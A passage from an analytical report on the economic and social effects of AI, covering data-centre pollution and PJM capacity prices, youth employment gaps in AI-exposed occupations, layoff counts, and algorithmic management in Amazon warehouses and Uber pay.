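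A more serious weakness is that the method relies on average emissions. It assigns data centres a share of the emissions from every power plant, including coal plants that might have run just as much without them. The true effect could be smaller, or larger if data centres are the reason a coal plant stays open. Han and colleagues call their results a first-order approximation and warn against using them to assign responsibility for any individual's illness.

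They also simulated one large technology company moving flexible work between its 13 American sites according to how much harm local power stations do. The estimated health cost fell by about a quarter, from $393 million to $292 million a year, and the company's electricity bill fell by 3%. As with the pollution controls in Southaven, much of the harm seems to depend on how companies power their computing.

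### The PJM capacity auction

Data centres can also raise electricity prices for everyone else on a grid. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C.

PJM must make sure there is enough power on the hottest afternoon of the year, so it pays power station owners to be available, in addition to what they earn for the electricity they produce. It sets these payments in an auction, normally held three years in advance. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes the aim as buying a target level of reserves at the lowest cost. Owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt (MW), PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and every owner whose offer is accepted receives the same price.

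Because of the single price, a little extra demand can be very expensive. In an invented example, a grid needs 100 units, and owners offer exactly 100 at $30 or less. The next five cost $300 each. Buying 100 units costs $3,000, but buying 105 costs $31,500 because the higher price applies to all of them.

Something similar happened in PJM. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, give the price per MW per day for each delivery year, which runs from June to May:

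| Delivery year | Price per MW-day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

A price cap prevented even higher prices in the last three auctions. In the latest, held in July 2026, PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, BTW Media reported.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%. Over four auctions, he put their share at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

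This is a but-for test applied to a whole market, and it gives a usable answer because every customer faces the same higher price.

The percentages still need care because the shares attributed to different causes might add up to more than the total. Lahvis and colleagues agree that data centres are the main cause of the present shortage, but also blame slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about future rules, which have stopped developers from building power stations in response to high prices. If developers could have built quickly, the same data centres would have raised prices much less. Both causes pass the but-for test, so a monitor who asked how much the building delays had cost could also attribute a large share of the $16.4 billion to them.

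The monitor also doesn't separate AI from other computing. AI probably accounts for most of the effect, because auction prices reflect expected growth in electricity use, and Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to drive most of that growth. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres was for data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel some of those projects, customers will have paid for unneeded capacity.

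Electricity suppliers buy capacity for their customers and recover the cost through bills. PJM serves about 67 million people, so $6.3 billion comes to around $94 per person for the year, though businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay a large part of that. PJM cautions that the auction total is not the final cost to customers, because some suppliers own power stations or have separate contracts. Capacity is also only one component of a bill, and the effect varies by state, utility and customer, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026).

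Average electricity bills in New Jersey were 17% to 20% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Lahvis and colleagues attribute this partly to the capacity auctions, but they do not say how much of the increase was due to data centres. The monitor's 46% cannot simply be applied to the increase in bills, because bills also depend on fuel and the upkeep of power lines.

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring said PJM's current rules made this impossible because every customer buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. New Jersey passed a law in July that requires data centres to pay for their own energy and the grid equipment they need, according to the Network for Public Health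 Law.

### When new demand lowers prices

A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because power lines and substations cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $100 million a year and sales of 1 billion kWh has a fixed cost of 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 250 million kWh and needs no new equipment, that falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $50 million a year to connect the data centre, it rises to 12 cents.

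Some evidence suggests that growing electricity demand need not raise prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, working with the consultancy Brattle, reported in 2025 that the states where demand had grown most since 2019 generally saw average retail electricity prices fall after adjusting for inflation. This correlation between states doesn't show that growing demand lowered prices, because cheap power may have attracted the new customers. Muller found that commercial electricity prices in Texas and Virginia, the two states whose data centres use the most power, were about 30% below the national average.

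An economics working paper tried to avoid that problem and found the opposite. It covers American counties from 1995 to 2020, according to Altiorem's *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*. To isolate growth that local conditions had not caused, the researchers predicted where data centres would appear from each county's closeness to existing long-distance fibre-optic cables and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these measures with the growth of data-centre revenue abroad. Data centres raised electricity prices, but also employment, wages and house prices, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026). Homeowners with jobs in the county may well have gained overall, while tenants living on pensions probably did not.

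The two findings can both be true. The IEA explains that new demand tends to lower prices where a grid has spare capacity and raise them where supply is tight. For much of the past 15 years, American electricity demand barely grew and many grids had spare capacity. PJM no longer does, so cases where new demand lowers prices are a poor guide to what its customers will pay before new power stations open. The state and county studies are also too old to reflect the recent auctions, since one ends in 2020 and higher capacity prices took effect only in June 2025.

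### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

The votes do not measure how large the harms are. Many people voted on unbuilt projects, and a resident who dislikes the noise or the loss of farmland may vote the same way as one whose bill has gone up. The results also provide little evidence about people who live far from any site, such as the West Virginians downwind of coal plants, who had no vote on what Virginia builds.

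Higher electricity bills can become a political issue without becoming an AI incident. A ballot measure has a date and a place, but it is a response to harm, not a harm itself. The AI Incident Database would at most count the higher bills behind it as an "issue". PJM's customers can find the price of every auction since 2024, and the market monitor's estimate of how much data centres added to it, in electricity market records rather than in AI incident data.

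## Young workers' hiring and layoffs attributed to AI

Payroll records can show changes in hiring that an incident database would miss. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most detailed American study of this kind, found no sign of AI causing job losses across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations.

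### How the Stanford study measured the gap

The three Stanford University economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers in total. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. It is large enough to track small groups, such as accountants in their early twenties, for which ordinary surveys have too few respondents. Large firms and AI-exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy as a whole.

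Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. The main measure in the Stanford study comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2024 rated the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Tasks that the model could speed up this much on its own count fully, and tasks that would also need extra software count half. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, four in the first group and two in the second, would score (4 + 1) / 10, or 0.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used scores based on GPT-4's ratings and sorted occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

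A high score does not mean that AI will replace the worker. If a task takes half as long, an employer may need fewer people, or customers may order more of the work because it has become cheaper.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

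Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers' departures, voluntary or not, became less common at both ends of the AI exposure scale, and fell at least as much at the most exposed end as at the least exposed. If firms had been replacing many of their junior staff, departures at the most exposed end should have risen.

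The best clue that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its assistant Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common (roughly, a typical difference between occupations), young people's employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. How often users worked with the model had no significant link with young people's employment.

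### Changes since 2025 and the comparison within firms

Successive versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* have given headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%, which are not all comparable. The 16%, from the November 2025 version, adjusts for changes that affected whole firms, whereas the 19% is a raw difference. The raw gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

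Suppose a software company loses customers and stops hiring while a supermarket chain expands. Young programmers will then do worse than young shelf stackers, even if AI has changed nothing. To remove this effect, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. If the software company had cut hiring equally for its programmers and its caretakers, the comparison would show no gap.

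With data to June 2026, the within-firm estimate is a relative decline of about 7% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11% for those in the next fifth. The larger decline in the less exposed group does not fit well with AI as the cause. The result also depends on which firms the sample includes. Under the stricter rules for including firms used in August 2025, the new estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, which is less than half the estimate at that time and could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the next fifth is about 12% and has barely changed.

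The raw gap has therefore grown while the evidence from within firms has weakened. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

### Rival explanations

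Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation to AI, because the US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar on the factor being tested. The table gives the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

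| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. Occupations such as construction are highly sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI, so high rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

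Another possibility is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected for it. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by about November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. Over-hiring cannot easily explain the remaining 17 points, which came later. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the sample also changes the results very little.

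However, the relative decline began in 2020, well before any firm could have replaced junior staff with ChatGPT. A slow, continuing change that started during the pandemic would produce much the same curve, and remote work is one candidate. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reported new research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. One reason may be that novices learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

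Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found in 2026 that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work faded. Nobody has fully explained the disagreement. The two teams also defined junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age.

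Outsourcing is harder to rule out, because jobs that people can do from home can often be done from another country. The Stanford study has no data on which jobs moved abroad, but it found a similar gap among occupations that are hard to do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Outsourcing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap from −18 to −9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, and its effect may be wrongly attributed to AI. Or AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The statistics cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the two figures are best treated as the ends of a range.

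It is also unclear how well the payroll sample represents the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The results are very similar for professional services, information and finance, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly for education, health care and public administration. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the Census Bureau revised its population estimates in 2024.

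### Evidence from other countries

France has had a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), published by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, used administrative records of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. A language model scored each one on how well AI could do its tasks, taking into account the need for expertise, physical presence and human contact.

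Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI after November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year. But fewer permanent contracts ended too, with a drop of 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

The French 28% is a fall in hires, so it is not comparable with the Stanford 19%, which concerns the number of people employed. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and in a normal year hires 30 and loses 30 (invented figures). If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, the firms hire 21.6 people and lose 23.1, so the number employed falls by only 1.5%.

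The Banque de France also surveyed firms about their use of AI and found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users and other firms. This is some evidence that AI had not yet reduced the number of jobs. But total employment can hold steady because existing employees stay in their jobs longer, which does not help new graduates who need vacancies.

Researchers including Magnus Lodefalk of Örebro University studied registers of Sweden's entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The Stanford within-firm estimate, based on one payroll company's clients, was similar, at 7% for the most exposed fifth of occupations. Lodefalk and his colleagues attributed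 the overall decline in job adverts mainly to a weak economy, not AI.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025), by contrast, found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, accounting and teaching. The study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. It then compared people who used chatbots, or whose employers encouraged them to, with those who did not. Users saved about 3% of their working time.

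The Danish study's design is stronger than comparing occupations because it uses data on who had adopted AI. But the records end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves, and the main comparison is between chatbot users and non-users who already had jobs, so it leaves out graduates whom nobody hired. The result is therefore good evidence that early chatbots did not cut the pay or hours of existing staff, but weak evidence about entry-level hiring since then.

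*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. In jobs that involve a lot of coding, employment grew for workers aged 30 to 49 but stagnated for younger ones, according to the immigration website Redim.

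A newer Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader slowdown. The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen for workers in highly exposed occupations. They were finding it harder to get a new job, but were not losing or leaving jobs more often than other workers.

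Recent American graduates do not seem to have unusually high unemployment either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey to examine June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate almost two points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

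This result is compatible with the Stanford one. A computer science graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the count of young programmers, but she doesn't raise the unemployment rate because she is employed. She still loses pay and career prospects. The survey is also small enough that it could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, using data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI. AI World reports that junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. The timing is suspiciously early, since ChatGPT was only a few months old and few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Some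 adopters may have held back hiring because they expected AI to improve, and others may have been technology companies that were cutting junior posts anyway.

Earlier forms of AI seem to have increased employment at the firms that used them. Using data from 2017 to 2020, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that French firms employed more workers and sold more after adopting AI. Employment grew when firms used AI for computer security, for example, and fell when they used it for administration. The result shows that productivity gains can outweigh job losses, but current systems can do much more than those studied and may not have the same effect.

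Young people are likely getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI in several countries, and AI is probably part of the reason. Estimates within firms suggest an effect of roughly 5% to 12%, and even that range may include causes other than AI.

### Why layoffs are a poor record

Layoff counts seem to be more direct evidence, because companies give reasons for layoffs. *Fortune* reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, which would be about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

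The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on what companies choose to announce. A company that over-hired or lost customers may prefer to blame AI, because investors are likely to see an automating firm as better managed than a shrinking one. Another company may have replaced a team with software but call the layoffs a "restructuring" to avoid a union dispute or bad publicity. Some companies give several reasons, as Qantas did for its 850 job cuts, and a tally can only include all 850 or none.

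Workers' own accounts give a much higher number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% of the 1,250 American workers surveyed said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That share of the roughly 160 million working Americans would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement because of AI.

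Sampling error cannot explain such a large difference, since the true share of workers who would say yes is probably between 2% and 4%. But workers rarely know why an employer cut a job, and someone who has read a lot about AI may suspect AI when the cause was a lost contract. The two figures come from people with different information and different reasons to blame AI, and neither group has to show what would have happened without it.

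Even if companies honestly reported every layoff caused by AI, the count would miss the main effect that the payroll studies found, which is reduced hiring of young workers. For example, suppose a hypothetical company has 100 junior analysts and a fifth of them leave each year. If it stops hiring juniors, it will have 80 after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. It will have eliminated almost half of its entry-level jobs without laying anyone off.

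AI may also be causing some layoffs. A 2026 analysis of California unemployment claims by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. In France, the Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI.

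### New York's checkbox

New York State has tried to get better information by asking employers. Firms with at least 50 full-time employees in the state generally have to give 90 days' notice of a large layoff. In March 2025 the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to the notice form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses. An employer that ticks the box has to specify the technology, such as AI or robots.

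Bloomberg reported that by early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices on the new form and none had ticked the box. The companies included Amazon, which had said publicly in 2025 that it expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce.

The zero count is evidence against the idea that companies were openly replacing large groups of New York workers with AI in that period, but it does not rule out AI playing a part in the layoffs. A manager who cuts staff to free up money for data centres, or who expects AI to do the work next year but has not installed it yet, can truthfully answer that automation is not the reason. Companies also have little to gain from ticking the box, which would give reporters and former employees an official document to quote.

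The checkbox still has an advantage over press releases, because every employer that files a notice has to answer the same question on a dated form. If some employers begin to tick the box, incident editors would have a named employer, a technology and a group of affected workers. But the form only covers large layoffs, so it will never record the analysts that the company in the example above did not hire.

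### Wages and inequality

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, although fewer openings might be expected to lower pay. Young recruits' starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. Pay for people who stayed at the same firm grew slightly more slowly in more exposed occupations, at all ages. Employers may be reluctant to change salaries quickly, or they may be cutting bonuses and overtime, which the data exclude. The payroll data also leave out freelancers, whose rates can fall much faster than salaries.

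Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed an occupation as highly exposed to AI if people used Claude for a lot of its work. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable change in employment. Wage growth was 10.7% lower for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% lower for service workers, while top earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

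This finding would mean that AI is already widening the gap between rich and poor, but an effect of 24% on service workers is hard to believe because much of their work is physical or face to face. Low-paid Americans also received unusually large pay rises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff. If pay growth then slowed more in some occupations than in others as it returned to normal, the difference could look like an effect of AI. The payroll data are a better guide to pay than occupational averages because they record what each individual earns, and they show no fall of this size.

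AI often narrows productivity gaps between workers in the same job. In *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, Nurski and Ruer (2024) reviewed the early research and found that the less experienced or less skilled workers in an occupation consistently gained the most productivity. In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant's suggestions in effect gave beginners the best agents' methods, drawn from those agents' conversations.

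Workers' productivity can become more equal without their pay becoming more equal. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers received very little of the value of the time they saved. These experiments also include only people who have jobs, so they miss any effect on people who aren't hired. The Stanford study found falling employment among young workers in customer service, among other occupations. An assistant that lets a beginner perform like an experienced worker may help the beginners who get hired, but it may also allow the company to hire fewer of them. The pay gap within the call centre would then shrink while the gap between its employees and people still looking for work grew.

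AI could widen or narrow inequality across the whole economy. Nurski and Ruer found that highly educated workers, women and younger people hold the jobs more exposed to AI in Europe. If AI mainly reduces demand for well-paid graduates, income differences between occupations could narrow, even as young graduates fall behind older ones. In the American payroll data, employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men, because more of the women worked in exposed occupations.

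## Monitoring, pace and pay in AI-managed work

Employment and salary records contain little information about how fast people have to work or how closely their employers monitor them. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched two incident collections for harms to workers, including those related to pace and monitoring. The data date from 1 August 2024.

The OECD's software tags each entry with the groups of people affected. Ledford found 600 American entries since January 2023 tagged "workers". The software had marked 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of entries in the whole monitor. In arts, entertainment and recreation, the share was 70%.

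The AI Incident Database had no such tag, so Ledford searched the text of its 3,545 news reports for seven terms, such as "firing", "scheduling" and "worker death". The terms appeared in reports about 127 of the 721 incidents. He read those reports and kept only the incidents in which AI had already affected somebody's work or safety at work, which left 57 (8% of the database). He excluded forecasts, staff disputes at AI companies and most deepfakes.

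No single search term worked well. Searching for "scheduling" found six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51. Searching for "compensation" found 33, of which only 11 concerned labour, partly because news reports also use the word for payments to customers. The search would have missed any incident whose reports contained none of the seven terms, so the true number may be higher than 57. The OECD's tag mixes people whose work AI takes over with engineers under pressure to build AI.

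Entertainment workers were probably over-represented in the OECD's entries, because journalists covered the 2023 Hollywood strikes heavily and actors' complaints about copied voices and faces made good stories.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) partly updates Ledford's findings. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify 1,256 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in November 2025, and 286 of them (23%) were classified as workplace incidents. The definition is much broader than Ledford's, so this does not mean that harm to workers has tripled. For example, it includes a lawyer filing a document with invented court cases, even if the client suffers most. GPT-5's classifications closely matched those of human coders on 100 incidents (a kappa of 0.85), but the researchers had already used those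 incidents to correct its instructions, so the score is probably too high.

The OECD's entries on labour still include general trends. One entry from March 2026, *AI-Driven Work Management Causes Harm to Workers* (2026), combines mental illness, unsafe conditions and fatal accidents among workers around the world.

### How common algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, assess, pay or dismiss workers. The software may include AI but often doesn't. For the OECD paper *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone in 2024, at firms with at least 20 employees in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

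TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, called the adoption rates "alarming". But a firm could count as an adopter by using a program that records working hours, which many employees would consider harmless. Most of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and a similar share thought the tools did too little to protect workers' health. The people they manage may see things differently.

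### How Amazon sets the pace

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) gives the most detailed account of algorithmic management in a warehouse. The Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders, wrote the report. The staff interviewed 135 people, mostly workers who had come forward, so the accounts are not a representative sample. Amazon supplied 285 documents, some of which confirm important details.

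In a warehouse with robots, a typical job works as follows:

1. *Task.* A robot brings a tall container of goods to the worker's station, and a screen shows what to take out. Another container often arrives immediately afterwards.
2. *Target.* Each job has an expected hourly rate, which varies by site. Workers reported rates of up to 450 items an hour for picking goods and 600 packages an hour on one packing machine, or one every six seconds. Some stations have a timer that counts the seconds since the last scan.
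3. *Monitoring.* Software adds up the time when a worker is logged out or inactive without a valid reason. Managers can see the total and ask for an explanation.
4. *Discipline.* Every week, the software compares workers' speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may receive a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal. Amazon says such dismissals are very rare.

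In one case from December 2023, a worker had 48 minutes of idle time and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon workers told the committee that they received no bonus for working faster. The company reports an average base wage of more than $23 an hour for full-time operations staff.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. This may be literally true, since the rates change from site to site and discipline depends on rank. But a ranking can put more pressure on workers than a fixed quota that everyone can meet, because somebody is always in the slowest 5%, however fast the whole building works. In 2020 Amazon softened this by sending automatic warnings only to people working at less than half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that limit still applies.

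Very little of this system needs AI. Robots use it to navigate, but counting scans and ranking workers takes only simple arithmetic. Factory managers were timing workers with stopwatches more than a century ago, and software now lets a company time every worker all day at almost no cost. Managers still set the target, the penalty and the time allowed for toilet breaks.

### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

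The Senate report found that Amazon's American warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in other companies' warehouses. Both can be true because Amazon is so large that it raises the average. To take invented figures, suppose Amazon employs half of all warehouse workers, and six in every 100 of its workers are injured each year, compared with three in every 100 at other companies. The industry average is then 4.5, so Amazon's rate is a third above the average but double that of its competitors.

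*Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found a similar ratio for serious injuries in 2024, using data that employers sent to the federal safety regulator, OSHA. About four in ten of Amazon's American workers were at sites where the overall injury rate had risen since 2023.

Amazon reports that the rate of injuries needing more than first aid in its American warehouses fell by 39% in the six years to 2025, including 16% in the last year. It also reports that the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell by 79% over the six years but did not change in the last year. The unions' measure of serious injuries also includes people whom Amazon moved to lighter duties, so it can stay high when fewer people miss work.

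Amazon also points out that its delivery operations recorded 6.3 injuries on the standard measure in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. The excess injuries are therefore in warehousing. The Senate report alleges that Amazon's first-aid staff keep some injuries out of the official figures by delaying referrals to doctors. Amazon denies manipulating its data.

Warehouses that promise next-day delivery would be busy even without monitoring, so a high injury rate does not show that monitoring causes injuries. Better evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020 and examined 42 possible influences on injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team thought that fear of dismissal made people work less safely. Some of these workers may also have been slow because they were already in pain, in which case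 the warning did not cause their higher risk.

Amazon stopped issuing warnings about speed in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the Project Soteria team concluded that the pause helped reduce injuries. Comparing periods with and without the warnings avoids the problem that slow workers differ from fast ones, but the pandemic also changed many other things, including how much unpaid leave workers could take. Amazon's leaders rejected the team's proposal to continue the pause.

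A second Amazon team later reviewed the work and disputed the link between speed and injury. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that Amazon said this team had found the results invalid. In July 2024, a judge in Washington State ruled for Amazon in a warehouse safety case, and the state's regulators appealed. In December 2024, Amazon settled a separate group of federal cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to ergonomic measures at its American warehouses.

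In a 2021 trial at one Amazon warehouse in Washington, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and their muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Output first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The trial was small and lasted about three months, but it suggests that Amazon could prevent many injuries without removing the robots or the monitoring. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, although the company says it uses job rotation in some form.

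Warehouse robots seem to have mixed effects on injuries. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones, and reported about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones in the robotic warehouses. Robots spare workers long walks and some heavy lifting, but also make it possible for them to repeat the same movement thousands of times in a shift.

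### Uber drivers' pay

Uber's software controls pay more directly. A driver logs in and waits for the app to offer a trip at a stated price, then accepts or declines. Until 2023, British fares depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. That year Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's fee separately for each trip, using location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

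Uber can also dismiss drivers by closing their accounts. In April 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that human staff had little more than a symbolic role in several such decisions, although Uber maintained that people had reviewed them.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used British data protection law to obtain the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The table compares average hourly pay in the year before dynamic pricing began with pay in the year after. The figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct fuel, insurance and other costs.

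| Hours counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The gap between the two rows suggests that most of the loss came from drivers spending more time waiting. The figures imply that drivers had a passenger, or were on the way to one, for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay per hour logged in would have fallen by only 3%.

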